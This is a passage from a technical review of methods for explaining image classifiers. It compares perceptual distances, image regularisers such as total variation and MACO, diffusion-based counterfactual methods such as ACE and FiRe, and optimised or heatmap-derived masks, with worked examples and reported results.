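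The activation penalty helped in all four tests, although the method led in only two. The gain in the first test is small, and Elliott and colleagues had chosen the layers using half of the 2,000 photographs in that test. The layers that worked best there were in the middle of the network, deeper than those that suit accentuation. Deeper layers can work here because a heatmap shows only where an invisible change lies, so it does not matter whether the change would look distorted if it were large enough to see.

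Recent counterfactual methods still use distances of this kind, usually alongside stronger regularisers. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) edits faces and chest X-rays using an objective that includes a perceptual loss, the distance between network activations for the edited and original images. A generative model and two masks also restrict the edit, so the results do not show how much the perceptual loss contributes.

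### Taking the distance from another network

Accentuation and the perceptual ball both measure distance inside the model they explain. This helps faithfulness, since no other model influences the picture, but any change that does not affect the penalised layers goes unpenalised. For example, if a classifier is insensitive to an eye being in the wrong place, a distance based on its late layers will be too.

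A second network can help if it responds to image changes that the first does not. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) gives some evidence for this. Images that matched a photograph in a late layer of one network were unrecognisable to people, but images that matched it in several networks, with the optimiser switching between them every few steps, could look natural. Much of a single network's insensitivity is therefore specific to that network.

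In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) measure distance in a separate network that resists adversarial attacks. They argue that features of ordinary networks are too brittle to measure similarity, because an optimiser can exploit the distance as easily as it exploits the classifier. In their main experiments, they study an ordinary VGG-19 classifier and measure distance with a robust ResNet-50. They add up the squared changes in activations at several depths, from the first layer to the last stage, dividing each layer's total by its number of activations so that large layers do not dominate.

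The method also optimises a whole path of images instead of a single one. Every image on the path comes from StyleGAN, an image generator that turns a short list of numbers, a latent code, into a picture. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the latent code that reproduces the seed image, and the code of a real photograph from the target class.
2. Connect the two codes with a straight line and place about ten points along it.
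3. Keep both ends fixed and adjust the points between them to minimise the sum of squared distances between neighbouring images. Ten steps of length 0.1 give a sum of 0.1, whereas a single jump of length 1 gives 1, so this favours short, even paths. A path that is as short as possible under a given distance is called a geodesic.
4. Release the far end and continue with an added term that rewards the target class there.
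5. At regular intervals, move the far end back to the point on the path that is closest to the seed and already belongs to the target class, then fill in new points between the rest.

The last image on the path is the counterfactual. Zaher and colleagues compared it with results from earlier methods that search the same generator one image at a time. The following distances are for photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, and were measured with two networks that were not used in the optimisation.

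| Distance used in the search | Pixel ℓ2 | Ordinary VGG-16 | Robust Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 1.60 | 2.90 |
| Pixels, as a penalty | 0.73 | 1.08 | 2.70 |
| Last layer of the explained classifier | 1.45 | 0.65 | 1.75 |
| Robust ResNet-50, with a path | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

All four methods flipped the decision in 92% to 98% of cases. The pixel penalty, as expected, gave the smallest pixel distance, but its images lay far from their seeds by both network measures. The images guided by the explained classifier's last layer were nearly as close to their seeds as the new method's by the ordinary network's measure, but more than five times as far by the robust network's. This would be expected if a late layer of an ordinary network does not respond to distortions that a robust network detects. The gap may be exaggerated, because a robust network is likely to give smaller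 distances for images that were kept close to their seeds using another robust network.

The table does not isolate the effect of the distance either, since the new method also optimises a path and starts from a real photograph of the target class. A cleaner test in the same paper kept the two end images fixed and changed only the rule for the images between them. Following a straight line between codes, or using pixel distances, gave warped or blended animals halfway. Features from an ordinary ResNet-50 did better but left fading and sudden changes of class, while the robust features gave smooth transitions. The distance was the main difference in this test, though the results were judged by eye.

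Zaher and colleagues go further, arguing that a robust distance penalises the directions that adversarial changes exploit. They cite their results against Browne and Swift, who had argued that no distance can separate explanations from attacks. The formula does not support their conclusion. It penalises a change by how far it moves the robust network's activations, and adversarial training makes those activations less sensitive to small, invisible changes. An invisible change that fools the ordinary classifier should therefore receive a small penalty, as it would under a distance that matched human vision perfectly. A robust distance gives visible distortion a large penalty. The protection against invisible changes more likely comes from the generator and from starting at a real photograph of the target class. A search that used the same robust distance but started from the seed would help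 to settle the question.

The layers that work best also differ from those in accentuation. Zaher and colleagues compared realism using R-FID, a version of FID based on a robust network's features, in which lower scores are better. The score was 12.2 with early layers of the robust ResNet-50, 9.3 with later layers, and 7.1 with all of them. The three settings ranked in the same order with a robust transformer network. The difference between 9.3 and 7.1 may not mean much, because the default setting, which also uses all the layers, scores 9.1 elsewhere in the paper. But later layers clearly did no harm here, whereas in accentuation they produced distortions.

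This is probably because the generator already excludes most distorted pictures and the late layers of robust networks retain more of what people see. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) gives an example of the latter using CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Inverting the features of a robust version from different random starts produced different images that were sometimes mirrored but kept the content of the original.

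The robust ResNet-50 used to measure distance was trained on ImageNet photographs, and it resists attacks only when they make small changes to similar images. Zaher and colleagues warn that the distance becomes less meaningful when the images come from a different domain or the path moves far from familiar images. For medical scans, a suitable robust network would have to be trained first. The robust network also affects which explanation appears. If the classifier relies on a cue that strongly changes the robust network's activations, showing that cue incurs a large distance penalty, and the optimiser may instead produce a change that has a smaller penalty but matters less to the classifier.

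## Keeping the optimised image natural

A closeness term limits how far an image moves from the seed, but an image can be close to a photograph without looking like one. Researchers therefore add regularisers that favour natural images, whatever the seed. *Feature Visualization* places these on a scale from no regulariser to a search over only real photographs. Those in between are based on increasingly strong assumptions about images, and each suppresses some real detail along with the noise.

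### Total variation and blurring

The weakest regularisers act on fine patterns. Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, write it for an image of height H and width W as

R(x) = (1/HW) · Σ ( |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)| + |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| ),

where x(i, j) is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. The optimiser then maximises s(x) − λR(x), with λ weighting roughness instead of distance.

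In a 10-by-10 image, faint one-pixel stripes that alternate between 0.50 and 0.52 have a total variation of 90 × 0.02/100 = 0.018. A sharp edge between a black half and a white half has 10 × 1/100 = 0.1, more than five times as much. The penalty therefore falls more heavily on the outline of an object than on the faint pattern that causes the problem. Spreading the edge over all ten columns does not lower the total variation, because the steps still add up to 1 in each row. The optimiser can reduce the penalty only by shortening the edge or lowering its contrast. Versions that square the differences also favour blurred edges, because several small steps then add less than one large step.

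Blurring the image after every optimisation step has a similar effect. An image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes, and blurring weakens the fine ones most. *Feature Visualization* points out that this amounts to a squared penalty on each wave, weighted by its frequency. Blurring removes edges as well as noise, but a bilateral filter, which averages only nearby pixels of similar value, preserves more of the edges.

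### Random shifts, crops and noise

Another approach alters the image slightly at random before each step and raises the target score of the altered version. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, scaling by up to 5%, rotations of up to 5 degrees and a second shift of up to 8 pixels. This suppresses one-pixel stripes, because a one-pixel shift swaps the light and dark columns and can reverse their effect on the score, while an iguana's eye still looks like an eye after the same shift. The method suppresses any pattern whose effect depends on exact alignment, so it would also hide the model's real sensitivity to small differences in position or angle.

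*Feature Accentuation* relies on random crops and noise instead. Small crops sharpened the images' details, but using only small crops produced tiny hallucinated objects. Mixing the full range of crop sizes in every step gave the most balanced results.

### Optimising frequencies instead of pixels

The optimiser can also adjust the wave patterns directly. The Fourier transform describes an image as a list of coefficients, one for each wave. Each coefficient has a magnitude, which is the wave's strength, and a phase, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. In the Fourier parameterisation, the optimiser changes the coefficients, multiplies each by a fixed weight that is larger for low frequencies, and converts the result into pixels.

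The weights slow the growth of fine patterns. With plain gradient steps, the weight scales both the gradient and the resulting change, so its effect is squared. A fine wave with a tenth of a broad wave's weight grows a hundred times more slowly under an equal gradient. The weights do not rule out any image or change which image scores highest, so *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method is a regulariser or only a faster way to reach the same result. The method changes which local optimum the optimiser reaches, and it reduced fine patterns even with every other regulariser switched off.

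This was not enough for larger recent networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the Fourier parameterisation to optimise images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer. The images had much more energy in high frequencies than photographs do, a problem that older networks such as VGG had not shown. Their method, MACO, fixes every Fourier magnitude at its average over natural photographs and lets the optimiser change only the phases. They chose this split because people recognise objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes prevents any fine pattern from becoming stronger than it is in an average photograph, and the method needs no λ.

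Fel and colleagues also measured what each part of MACO contributes, using FlexiViT, another vision transformer.

| Parameterisation | Random changes | FID (lower is better) | Class logit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | None | 312.5 | 12.4 |
| Fourier | Standard set | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fixed magnitudes | None | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fixed magnitudes | Noise | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Fixed magnitudes | Noise and crops | 208.1 | 5.05 |

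Fixing the magnitudes gave a clearly better FID than the Fourier weights only when combined with noise and crops. Without these random changes, the FID was slightly worse, so the constraint alone does not explain MACO's results. Under both parameterisations, images that looked more natural reached lower logits.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the images helped people predict a model's response. They asked 174 participants which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate a class more. Participants who had seen MACO images optimised for that class answered more accurately than those who had seen Fourier images. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than participants who had seen no images.

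For accentuation, MACO can take its magnitudes from the seed image instead of an average. *Feature Accentuation* compared the pixel, Fourier and MACO parameterisations by eye, on InceptionV1 only. Optimising pixels tended to produce adversarial noise. Fourier and MACO both produced recognisable changes, but the MACO images were slightly noisier and had less contrast. The paper suggests that MACO is too restrictive for optimisation that starts from a photograph, and recommends Fourier for most purposes, though MACO may suit deeper networks.

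The result is still plausible, because a regular pattern such as stripes consists of high magnitudes at a few frequencies. An image that must keep the seed's magnitudes cannot gain strong stripes across the whole picture unless the seed already has similarly high magnitudes at those frequencies.

The best combination of these regularisers also depends on the target score. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested them inside the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, optimising its compressed image codes instead of pixels. For single channels of a layer, mild total variation and a smoothed gradient helped. They also tested features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations with a larger set of features, few of them active at once. Images for these features were better without either regulariser and with a penalty that kept the code's mean and spread in their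 normal range. For one feature, stronger regularisation turned a muddy texture into cables, which also appeared in the training images that activated the feature. Regularisation can therefore help an optimiser escape a poor local optimum as well as remove noise.

The starting point mattered even more in these tests. When the researchers started the optimisation from random noise, it ended in noise for every channel and feature they tried, but starting from an image made by the generator produced recognisable structure. They too judged the results by eye, and they tested only a few channels and features of one layer.

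### Matching the activations of real photographs

A stronger assumption is that a natural image should produce the same distribution of activations as real photographs. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) rely on this assumption instead of maximising the target score. They collect reference photographs, either of the class or the ones that most activate the chosen unit, and adjust the image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as theirs.

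The matching works on one channel at a time. Suppose a channel has activations 9, 7, 8 and 1 at four positions in the current image, and the references have average values of 6, 2, 1 and 0 when sorted from highest to lowest. The method assigns the highest reference value to the position with the highest current activation, the second highest to the second, and so on, so the four positions receive the targets 6, 1, 2 and 0. The loss is the average squared difference between the activations and these targets. The optimiser keeps one strong response and weakens the other two, which suppresses the repeated eyes or wheels that often fill optimised images. The method also adds small penalties on total variation and on the overall size of the pixel values.

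ResNet50 recognised 99.9% of the images that VITAL made for its classes, compared with 29% for MACO and 21% for the Fourier method. CLIP, which was not used in the optimisation, recognised 67% of the VITAL images, 13% of the MACO images and 69% of real photographs. In a study, 58 participants also rated the VITAL images as clearer and described them in words closer to the correct class.

The low scores for MACO should be read with some caution. Fel and colleagues had reported that six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made for a related network. Their images were 512 by 512 pixels, while Görgün and colleagues ran MACO at 224 pixels, so the settings may account for much of the difference.

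A more basic problem is that an image optimised to match photographs of a class also reproduces whatever those photographs have in common, including any features that don't affect the class logit. For example, grass may appear behind a bird because birds often stand on grass. Görgün and colleagues address this, mainly for units inside the network, by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the target unit. The result then depends on how accurate that estimate is.

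### Passing the gradient through a diffusion model

Generative models make the strongest assumptions because they learn what images look like from a large collection of photographs. One difficulty with using diffusion models for counterfactuals is that they work on noisy images, while the classifier was trained on clean ones.

DiME, a method from 2022, uses the classifier's gradient to steer denoising towards the target class. Zeng and colleagues explain that it is slow because, at each step, it has to denoise the current image through all the remaining steps to give the classifier a clean image.

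ACE, the method of *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, uses the diffusion model as a filter in front of the classifier. It minimises

L(F(x), y′) + λ · d(x, x₀),

where L is the classifier's error with respect to the desired class y′, and d is the ℓ1 or ℓ2 distance. The filter F adds some noise to the image and removes it in a few denoising steps, such as 5 out of 50 for small photographs of faces. The backward pass runs from the classifier through these denoising steps to the pixels. If denoising erases a faint pattern, the pattern cannot affect the classifier's error, so the optimiser gains nothing by adding it. A second stage uses inpainting to restore the parts of the seed that did not need to change.

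For a smile classifier, ACE with the ℓ1 distance had an FID of 1.27, against 3.17 for DiME, and ran 3.6 times faster. It was less reliable on ImageNet. Its flip rate there (the share of attempts that change the decision as intended) ranged from 47% to 97% across three pairs of classes and two distances.

In August 2026, Zeng and colleagues changed the procedure again. FiRe keeps the image at a single noise level instead of moving from high noise to low:

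1. Mix the seed image with random noise, in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4.
2. Predict a clean image from the mixture in one step, using a network trained for this purpose.
3. Run the classifier on the clean image and pass its gradient back through the prediction to the noisy image.
4. Adjust the noisy image and predict again, until the target class has a probability of at least 0.85 or the method has made 15 updates.

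FiRe produced 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME, the strongest recent method in the comparison, and with an eighth of the arithmetic. For smiles in larger face photographs, it did better than MaskDiME on FID (1.98 against 2.51) and flip rate (99.9% against 99.4%). It scored lower on COUT (0.62 against 0.69), which measures how early the decision moves as the changed pixels are inserted. However, FiRe needs a separate prediction network for each set of images, and training one took between 8.5 and 20.4 hours on four processors.

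The fixed noise level explains only part of FiRe's low FID. In the basic version, replacing the changing noise levels with a fixed one lowered the FID from 31.5 to 19.1. Adding masks that limit where the image may change lowered it to 4.0, and finer control of the updates, including the early stop, accounted for the rest of the improvement.

The amount of noise itself acts as a regulariser, as Zeng and colleagues found when they varied it.

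| Share of noise | Flip rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.3% | 5.37 |
| 0.4 | 99.9% | 1.98 |
| 0.6 | 99.9% | 8.14 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 12.6 |

With little noise, the image keeps so much of the seed that some decisions do not flip. More noise erases more of the seed, and the prediction network has to fill in what is missing.

### Regularisers as assumptions about probability

Zhou and colleagues interpret every such penalty as a statement about which images are probable. An image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) also maximises the exponential of that quantity, which splits into two factors:

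exp(s(x) − λR(x)) = exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x)).

The second factor acts as a prior, which gives each image a probability before the model's score is considered. Choosing total variation as R means assuming that an image becomes exponentially less probable as its roughness increases. The optimiser returns the single most probable image, the one that maximises the product.

The most probable image under a distribution can be very unlike a typical one. Suppose each of the 150,528 values in a colour image is an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable image is 0 everywhere, a uniform grey. Yet almost every random draw lies about √150,528 ≈ 388 units away from it, and practically none looks uniform. Zhou and colleagues argue that regularised optimisation has the same defect, because it returns an extreme stimulus that need not resemble the images that normally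 activate a feature.

A closeness term can also be treated as a prior, centred on the seed image. With a squared pixel distance, the prior exp(−λ‖x − x₀‖²) is a bell curve around the seed, and a larger λ makes it narrower. In the two-pixel example with weights (3, 4) and λ = 1, multiplying this prior by exp(3u + 4v) moves the peak away from the seed by (1.5, 2), the same change as before. A budget is a prior that gives equal probability to all images within ε of the seed and none to the rest. A penalty on activations gives equal probability to all images with the same activations, which is why a late layer permits a rearranged flamingo. Combining a closeness term with a regulariser for naturalness multiplies the two priors, so the result has to be reasonably probable under both.

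For the bell curve around the seed, the peak is a better picture than a random draw. The curve treats every pixel as independent, so a draw would look like the seed with grain all over it. The objection to peaks therefore does not apply here. Drawing typical images instead of the most probable one helps only if the prior describes natural images well, as a diffusion model does.

### Drawing typical images for DINOv3

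Zhou and colleagues therefore draw images at random instead of searching for a peak. Their method, EnergyDPS, starts from noise and runs a diffusion model. At each denoising step it estimates the clean image, computes the gradient of the feature's activation for that estimate, and moves the image in that direction. The results approximate random draws from the distribution of natural images, reweighted towards high activation. The method uses no seed image, so it explains a feature in general rather than its response to one photograph.

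They compared it with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, a large vision model. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce images that activate the feature. They tuned all three methods to reach similar activations and scored image quality with two automatic measures, QualiCLIP and NRQM. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images shared a concept, without knowing which method had produced it.

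| Measure (higher is better, except activation) | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Human rating | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| GPT-5.4 rating | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini rating | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The ratings are stronger evidence than the image-quality scores, because a method that draws on a model of photographs should score well on quality whatever it explains. EnergyDPS was also barely ahead of DiffExplainer on NRQM. A shared concept is harder to produce by chance, and the raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS. But none of these measures tests whether the concept people recognised is what activates the feature. EnergyDPS is also slower than the optimisation methods and needs more memory.

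### What comes from the model and what from the prior

Researchers disagree about how strong a prior an explanation should use. Those who favour strong priors argue that an explanation is useless if nobody can read it, and the Fourier images in the study by Fel and colleagues were nearly unreadable. Others object that with a strong prior, a viewer cannot tell which details the model responds to and which the prior supplied. *Feature Visualization* raised this problem in 2017, and Görgün and colleagues still gave it in 2025 as a reason to avoid generative models. *Feature Accentuation* says its main advantage is that it uses no generator, because everything in the picture then comes from the model under study.

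Experiments with generators support the concern. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* passes its unfinished counterfactuals through the diffusion model without guidance from the classifier. After this step, about as many facial attributes differed from the seed as before, but the pattern of differences was much closer to the correlations in the training photographs, with the measured deviation falling from 3.05 to 1.68. The paper counts this as a success because the generator has captured how attributes go together, but reproducing those correlations can also make the images less faithful to the classifier.

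The target score often leaves room for such additions. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided the image increasingly strongly towards a fixed text prompt while keeping a DINOv3 feature's activation between 16.1 and 17.7, and the content of the images changed greatly. Väth and colleagues' changes for an untrained network are an extreme case.

Strong priors can also hide cues that a model relies on. Suppose a classifier of medical scans relies on a faint, regular grid that one scanner leaves on its images. Total variation would weaken the grid, MACO's fixed magnitudes would limit the grid's strength, and a diffusion model trained on scans from other machines would probably remove it. Fel and colleagues warn that showing a spurious feature may require an image with unnatural frequencies, and Zhou and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural evidence that the model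 uses.

This risk is smaller for cues that are common in the generator's training images. Zeng and colleagues used FiRe on a chest X-ray classifier that relied on pacemakers, and removing the pacemaker from the image flipped the decision every time. ACE's images suggested that a frown makes one classifier more likely to label a face as old. When the researchers photographed a person without and with a frown, the label changed from young to old, but a single person is little evidence.

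Weak regularisers also bias the image. Total variation favours flat areas, and random shifts favour patterns that do not depend on exact position. The advantage of a weak regulariser is that its biases are simple enough to state in advance, whereas a generator's biases come from millions of learned weights. Running the same seed image with each kind can help to show whether a cue comes from the generator. If the cue also appears without the generator, the generator cannot be its only source. If it appears only with the generator, the generator may have added it, or the weak regulariser may have failed to make it visible, and only a test on the model can show which.

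## Limiting which parts of the image may change

Closeness terms and image priors apply to the whole picture, whereas a mask limits where the picture may change at all. It gives each pixel a value M between 0 and 1, and the final image is

M · (edited image) + (1 − M) · x₀.

Each pixel keeps its value from the seed image where M is 0, shows the full edit where M is 1, and blends the two where M is in between.

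A mask also makes adversarial changes harder to hide. In the earlier linear example, shifting each of 150,528 values by 0.01 raised the score by about 15. If a mask lets only a tenth of the picture change, each value there must shift by 0.1 for the same gain, which people are more likely to notice. Meaningless patterns can still fill that region, so the methods below combine the mask with an image prior or a smoothness rule.

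### Masks taken from the largest changes

ACE, the method of *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, first optimises the image through a diffusion model, which may alter someone's hair when the target is only a smile. Its second stage restores the seed wherever the first stage changed little:

1. Subtract the seed from the unfinished counterfactual, add up the absolute differences over the three colour channels, and divide by the largest result in the picture.
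2. Give each pixel the highest value in the 15-by-15 square around it, so that the mask extends a little beyond each change.
3. Set M to 1 wherever this value exceeds a threshold, between 0.05 and 0.15 depending on the dataset, and to 0 elsewhere.
4. Add some noise to the unfinished counterfactual and denoise it again. Before each denoising step, replace everything outside the mask with the seed image at the same noise level.

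The last step adapts RePaint, an inpainting method that fills in part of an image to match the rest. The diffusion model receives the real surroundings at every denoising step, so it can fit the edited region to them.

For smiles, denoising without a mask gave an FID of 8.31, against 1.27 with the mask. The mask also reduced the average number of facial attributes that differed from the seed, from 3.43 to 2.94, and the flip rate stayed above 99.8%. Part of the improvement in FID is automatic, because the mask copies pixels from the same photographs that FID uses for comparison. When the researchers compared the results with other photographs, the gap was still large, at 10.30 without the mask and 3.97 with it.

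Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, object that the largest changes may come from the diffusion model rather than the classifier. The threshold is relative, so one large irrelevant change can cause smaller ones that matter to be removed. If the largest change is some hair that the generator recolours by 0.6, a threshold of 0.15 removes every change below 0.09 that is not near a larger one. The high flip rate shows that enough of the decisive changes usually survive, but other changes may survive with them.

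### Masks taken from the classifier's heatmap

The alternative is to choose the region before editing, using a heatmap that scores each part of the seed image by its contribution to a class. Luu and colleagues use Score-CAM, which adds up the activation maps of a late layer, weighting each by its measured influence on the class score. Their mask allows changes where the heatmap for the original class exceeds 0.5, and they edit that region using Stable Diffusion and the classifier's gradient.

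Luu and colleagues set the gradient to zero outside the mask. They prove that the masked gradient points less than 90 degrees away from the full one, so a small enough step still moves the decision the right way. In the two-pixel example with weights (3, 4), a step of length 1 along the full gradient raises the score by 5. If the mask opens only the second pixel, the angle is 37 degrees and a step of the same length along the masked gradient raises the score by 4. Luu and colleagues consider this slower progress an advantage because it gives the classifier's gradient more steps to build up a visible change.

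A mask that is too small can make the target class unreachable. On 100 images, raising the heatmap threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 improved COUT, which is higher when changes move the decision early, from 0.79 to 0.84, but lowered the flip rate from 100% to 95%.

Ntrougkas and colleagues applied a heatmap mask to deepfake detectors. Their method, Counter-DECEIVR, edits with a rectified flow model, a generator that moves between noise and images along nearly straight paths:

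1. Encode the manipulated face as a latent code and run the generator backwards, from the image towards noise, in 28 steps.
2. Run it forwards again, at first steering straight back towards the seed image.
3. From a chosen step on, let the generator follow its own learned direction. At each step, estimate the finished picture, run the detector on it and compute the gradient that makes "real" more likely.
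4. Add a move along this gradient, a tenth as long as the generator's own step at first and a twentieth by the end.
5. Do this only inside the mask. Outside it, keep steering back to the seed.

The straight paths make the estimate in the third step sharp enough for the detector even when much noise remains. The mask comes from Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that resembles Score-CAM but takes its weights from gradients. The mask is soft, so the edit fades out at its borders. Ntrougkas and colleagues also ran the method without the mask, changing nothing else.

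| Measure | No mask | Grad-CAM mask |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 100% | 99.8% |
| COUT (higher is better) | 0.617 | 0.815 |
| FID | 21.25 | 18.65 |
| LPIPS, a perceptual distance from the seed | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| SSIM, structural similarity to the seed | 0.866 | 0.963 |

The better LPIPS and SSIM scores are unsurprising, since the mask restores much of the seed. The rise in COUT is more informative, because it means the detector's decision now depends on a smaller part of the change. The experiment does not show that the heatmap marked the right place, which would require a comparison with a mask of the same size elsewhere on the face.

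### Scaling heatmaps across many images

Raw heatmap values have no natural scale, so software usually stretches each map to run from 0 to 1. *Feature Accentuation* explains why this makes the mask misleading. The iguana photograph has almost nothing that raises the "school bus" logit, but stretching its heatmap would turn the faint values into bright regions, so the mask would reveal the added bus features instead of hiding them. The opposite error occurs in a photograph full of bananas, where stretching can dim bananas even though they all matter.

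To avoid this, the method collects the heatmap values for one feature over a large set of natural images. The user chooses two percentiles of these values, P₁ and P₂, and a region with value u receives the mask value

- 0, if u ≤ P₁
- (u − P₁)/(P₂ − P₁), if u lies between P₁ and P₂
- 1, if u ≥ P₂.

Suppose P₁ is 2 and P₂ is 10 for "school bus". A region of a bus photograph with value 12 is fully visible, and one with value 4 is a quarter visible. If the iguana's highest value is 0.5, the mask is 0 everywhere and the viewer sees the unchanged photograph.

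This mask serves a different purpose from ACE's. Accentuation may hardly change a photograph that already shows a feature strongly, but change an unrelated one a great deal. A large change can therefore mean that the feature was absent, and a mask based on the largest changes would highlight the wrong pictures. ACE is used to find changes that would lead to a different decision, so large changes are a more reasonable guide there.

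Accentuation also uses the mask to set the opacity of the finished image, which hides changes without restricting the optimiser. The blended image may score lower than the optimised one, and a user has to run the model on the blended image to find out.

Ntrougkas and colleagues scale each heatmap separately and fix its average at 0.5, so their mask allows as much change when the evidence is weak as when it is strong. This matters less in their case because they explain only faces that the detector has correctly classified as fake.

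### Optimising the mask itself

A heatmap need not come from a formula. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let the optimiser search for the mask while fixing what happens inside it. The only permitted edit is to delete information by blurring it, covering it with a constant colour or replacing it with noise. They look for the smallest deletion that makes the class probability s collapse:

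minimise s(x_M) + λ₁ · ΣM + λ₂ · Σ|∇M|^β.

Here x_M is the seed with the part marked by M deleted. The second term measures the deleted area. The third penalises ragged shapes. It is a form of total variation on the mask, where ∇M is the difference between neighbouring mask values and β is usually 3. A reversed version searches for the smallest region that preserves the class when everything else is deleted.

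Such a mask can reveal a misleading cue. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the network, and the training photographs appeared to contain more spoons than jars. Because of the penalties, however, the method gave no useful masks for very small objects.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are hard to choose. With λ₁ at 0.0001, deleting one more cell of the mask is worthwhile if the class probability falls by more than 0.0001, but there is no rule for how much smoothness to give up for the same fall. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, point out that different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. They fix the area instead. They find the mask with the highest class score among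 all sufficiently smooth masks that keep, say, 10% of the picture, then repeat this for other areas. The smallest area that reaches a required score gives the "extremal" mask.

To enforce the area, the researchers sort the mask's values and penalise their distance from a list of zeros followed by ones. For a ten-cell mask that keeps 20%, the list is eight zeros and two ones. This penalty also has a weight, but they make the weight as large as possible, so it has little effect on which mask is chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still gives this reduced sensitivity to λ as the main advantage of the area constraint.

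Fixing the area also shows how evidence accumulates. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping the best 15% gave a higher score than keeping the whole photograph. Deleting the most important 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything.

### How a mask can create new edges

An optimised mask can add patterns to an image when it should only remove content. Suppose a patch of sky has the value 0.8 everywhere, and deletion replaces pixels with a grey of 0.5. A mask that deletes every other column produces stripes, although neither the sky nor the grey contains an edge. If the mask has one free value per pixel, the optimiser can create almost any pattern this way, including adversarial ones.

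In one case Fong and Vedaldi found, a mask caused a network to miss a pole in the middle of a photograph by adding sharp marks to the sky, while the pole itself stayed in place. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) cites this example as a weakness of the approach. Blurring the masked area is safer than replacing it with a constant colour or noise, since blurring creates less contrast. Fong and Vedaldi also shifted the mask by a few pixels at random during optimisation, and optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells before enlarging it. As a check, they smoothed the finished masks, cut them to simple shapes and applied them to 5,000 images. The class probability still fell quickly under all three kinds of deletion, so the effect did not depend on fine detail in the masks.

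Smooth masks cannot separate fine patterns that lie close together, such as the strings of a harp and the child playing it. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, therefore apply the mask to a different description of the picture. Their method, ShearletX, represents an image as a sum of shearlets, elongated patterns of many sizes, positions and directions. It chooses the share k of each shearlet to keep:

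maximise s(k) − λ₁ · Σk − λ₂ · Σ|x_k|.

The first term is the average class probability when random noise replaces whatever the mask removes. The second term favours keeping few shearlets. The third penalises the pixel values of x_k, the image rebuilt from the kept shearlets alone, and so removes blurry areas that the classifier does not need.

The method has no smoothness term, because Kolek and colleagues prove that this kind of mask cannot create new edges in an idealised image of unlimited resolution. As shearlets become finer, their strengths shrink slowly at an edge and fast elsewhere. The mask multiplies these strengths by numbers between 0 and 1, which cannot make a fast decline slow. Real images have limited resolution, so the result holds only approximately for them.

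Kolek and colleagues introduced two scores to test this. The hallucination score is the number of edge pixels in the explanation that are absent from the seed, divided by the number of edge pixels in the seed. If the seed has 2,000 edge pixels and the explanation adds 400, the score is 0.2. The conciseness-preciseness score is the share of the class probability that remains, divided by the share of the image information that remains. An explanation that keeps 90% of the probability with 30% of the information scores 3, while the untouched photograph scores 1. They measured information in three ways, one based on entropy, one on the sum of the absolute pixel values, and one on the sum of the absolute values of the method's own coefficients.

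Kolek and colleagues compared four methods on 500 random ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18 classifier. Pixel masks without a smoothness constraint had extremely high hallucination scores, and one created a false barn in a photograph of a real one. The smooth masks of Fong and colleagues, which kept 20% of the picture, added almost no edges. ShearletX added somewhat more, but far fewer than the unconstrained masks, and its conciseness-preciseness scores were better than those of the smooth masks on all three measures. It also had better hallucination and conciseness-preciseness scores than the same method with wavelets, which are simpler patterns that capture edges less efficiently. The unconstrained masks scored best on the entropy measure, but Kolek and colleagues disqualified them for their false edges.

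The low hallucination scores support the theory, but the information result needs some caution. ShearletX should do well on one of the three measures of information, the sum of pixel values, because it directly penalises that sum. The hallucination score counts only edges, so it would miss the false colours that ShearletX can produce when colour does not matter to the classifier. ShearletX also takes 54 seconds per image, compared with 12 for the smooth masks.

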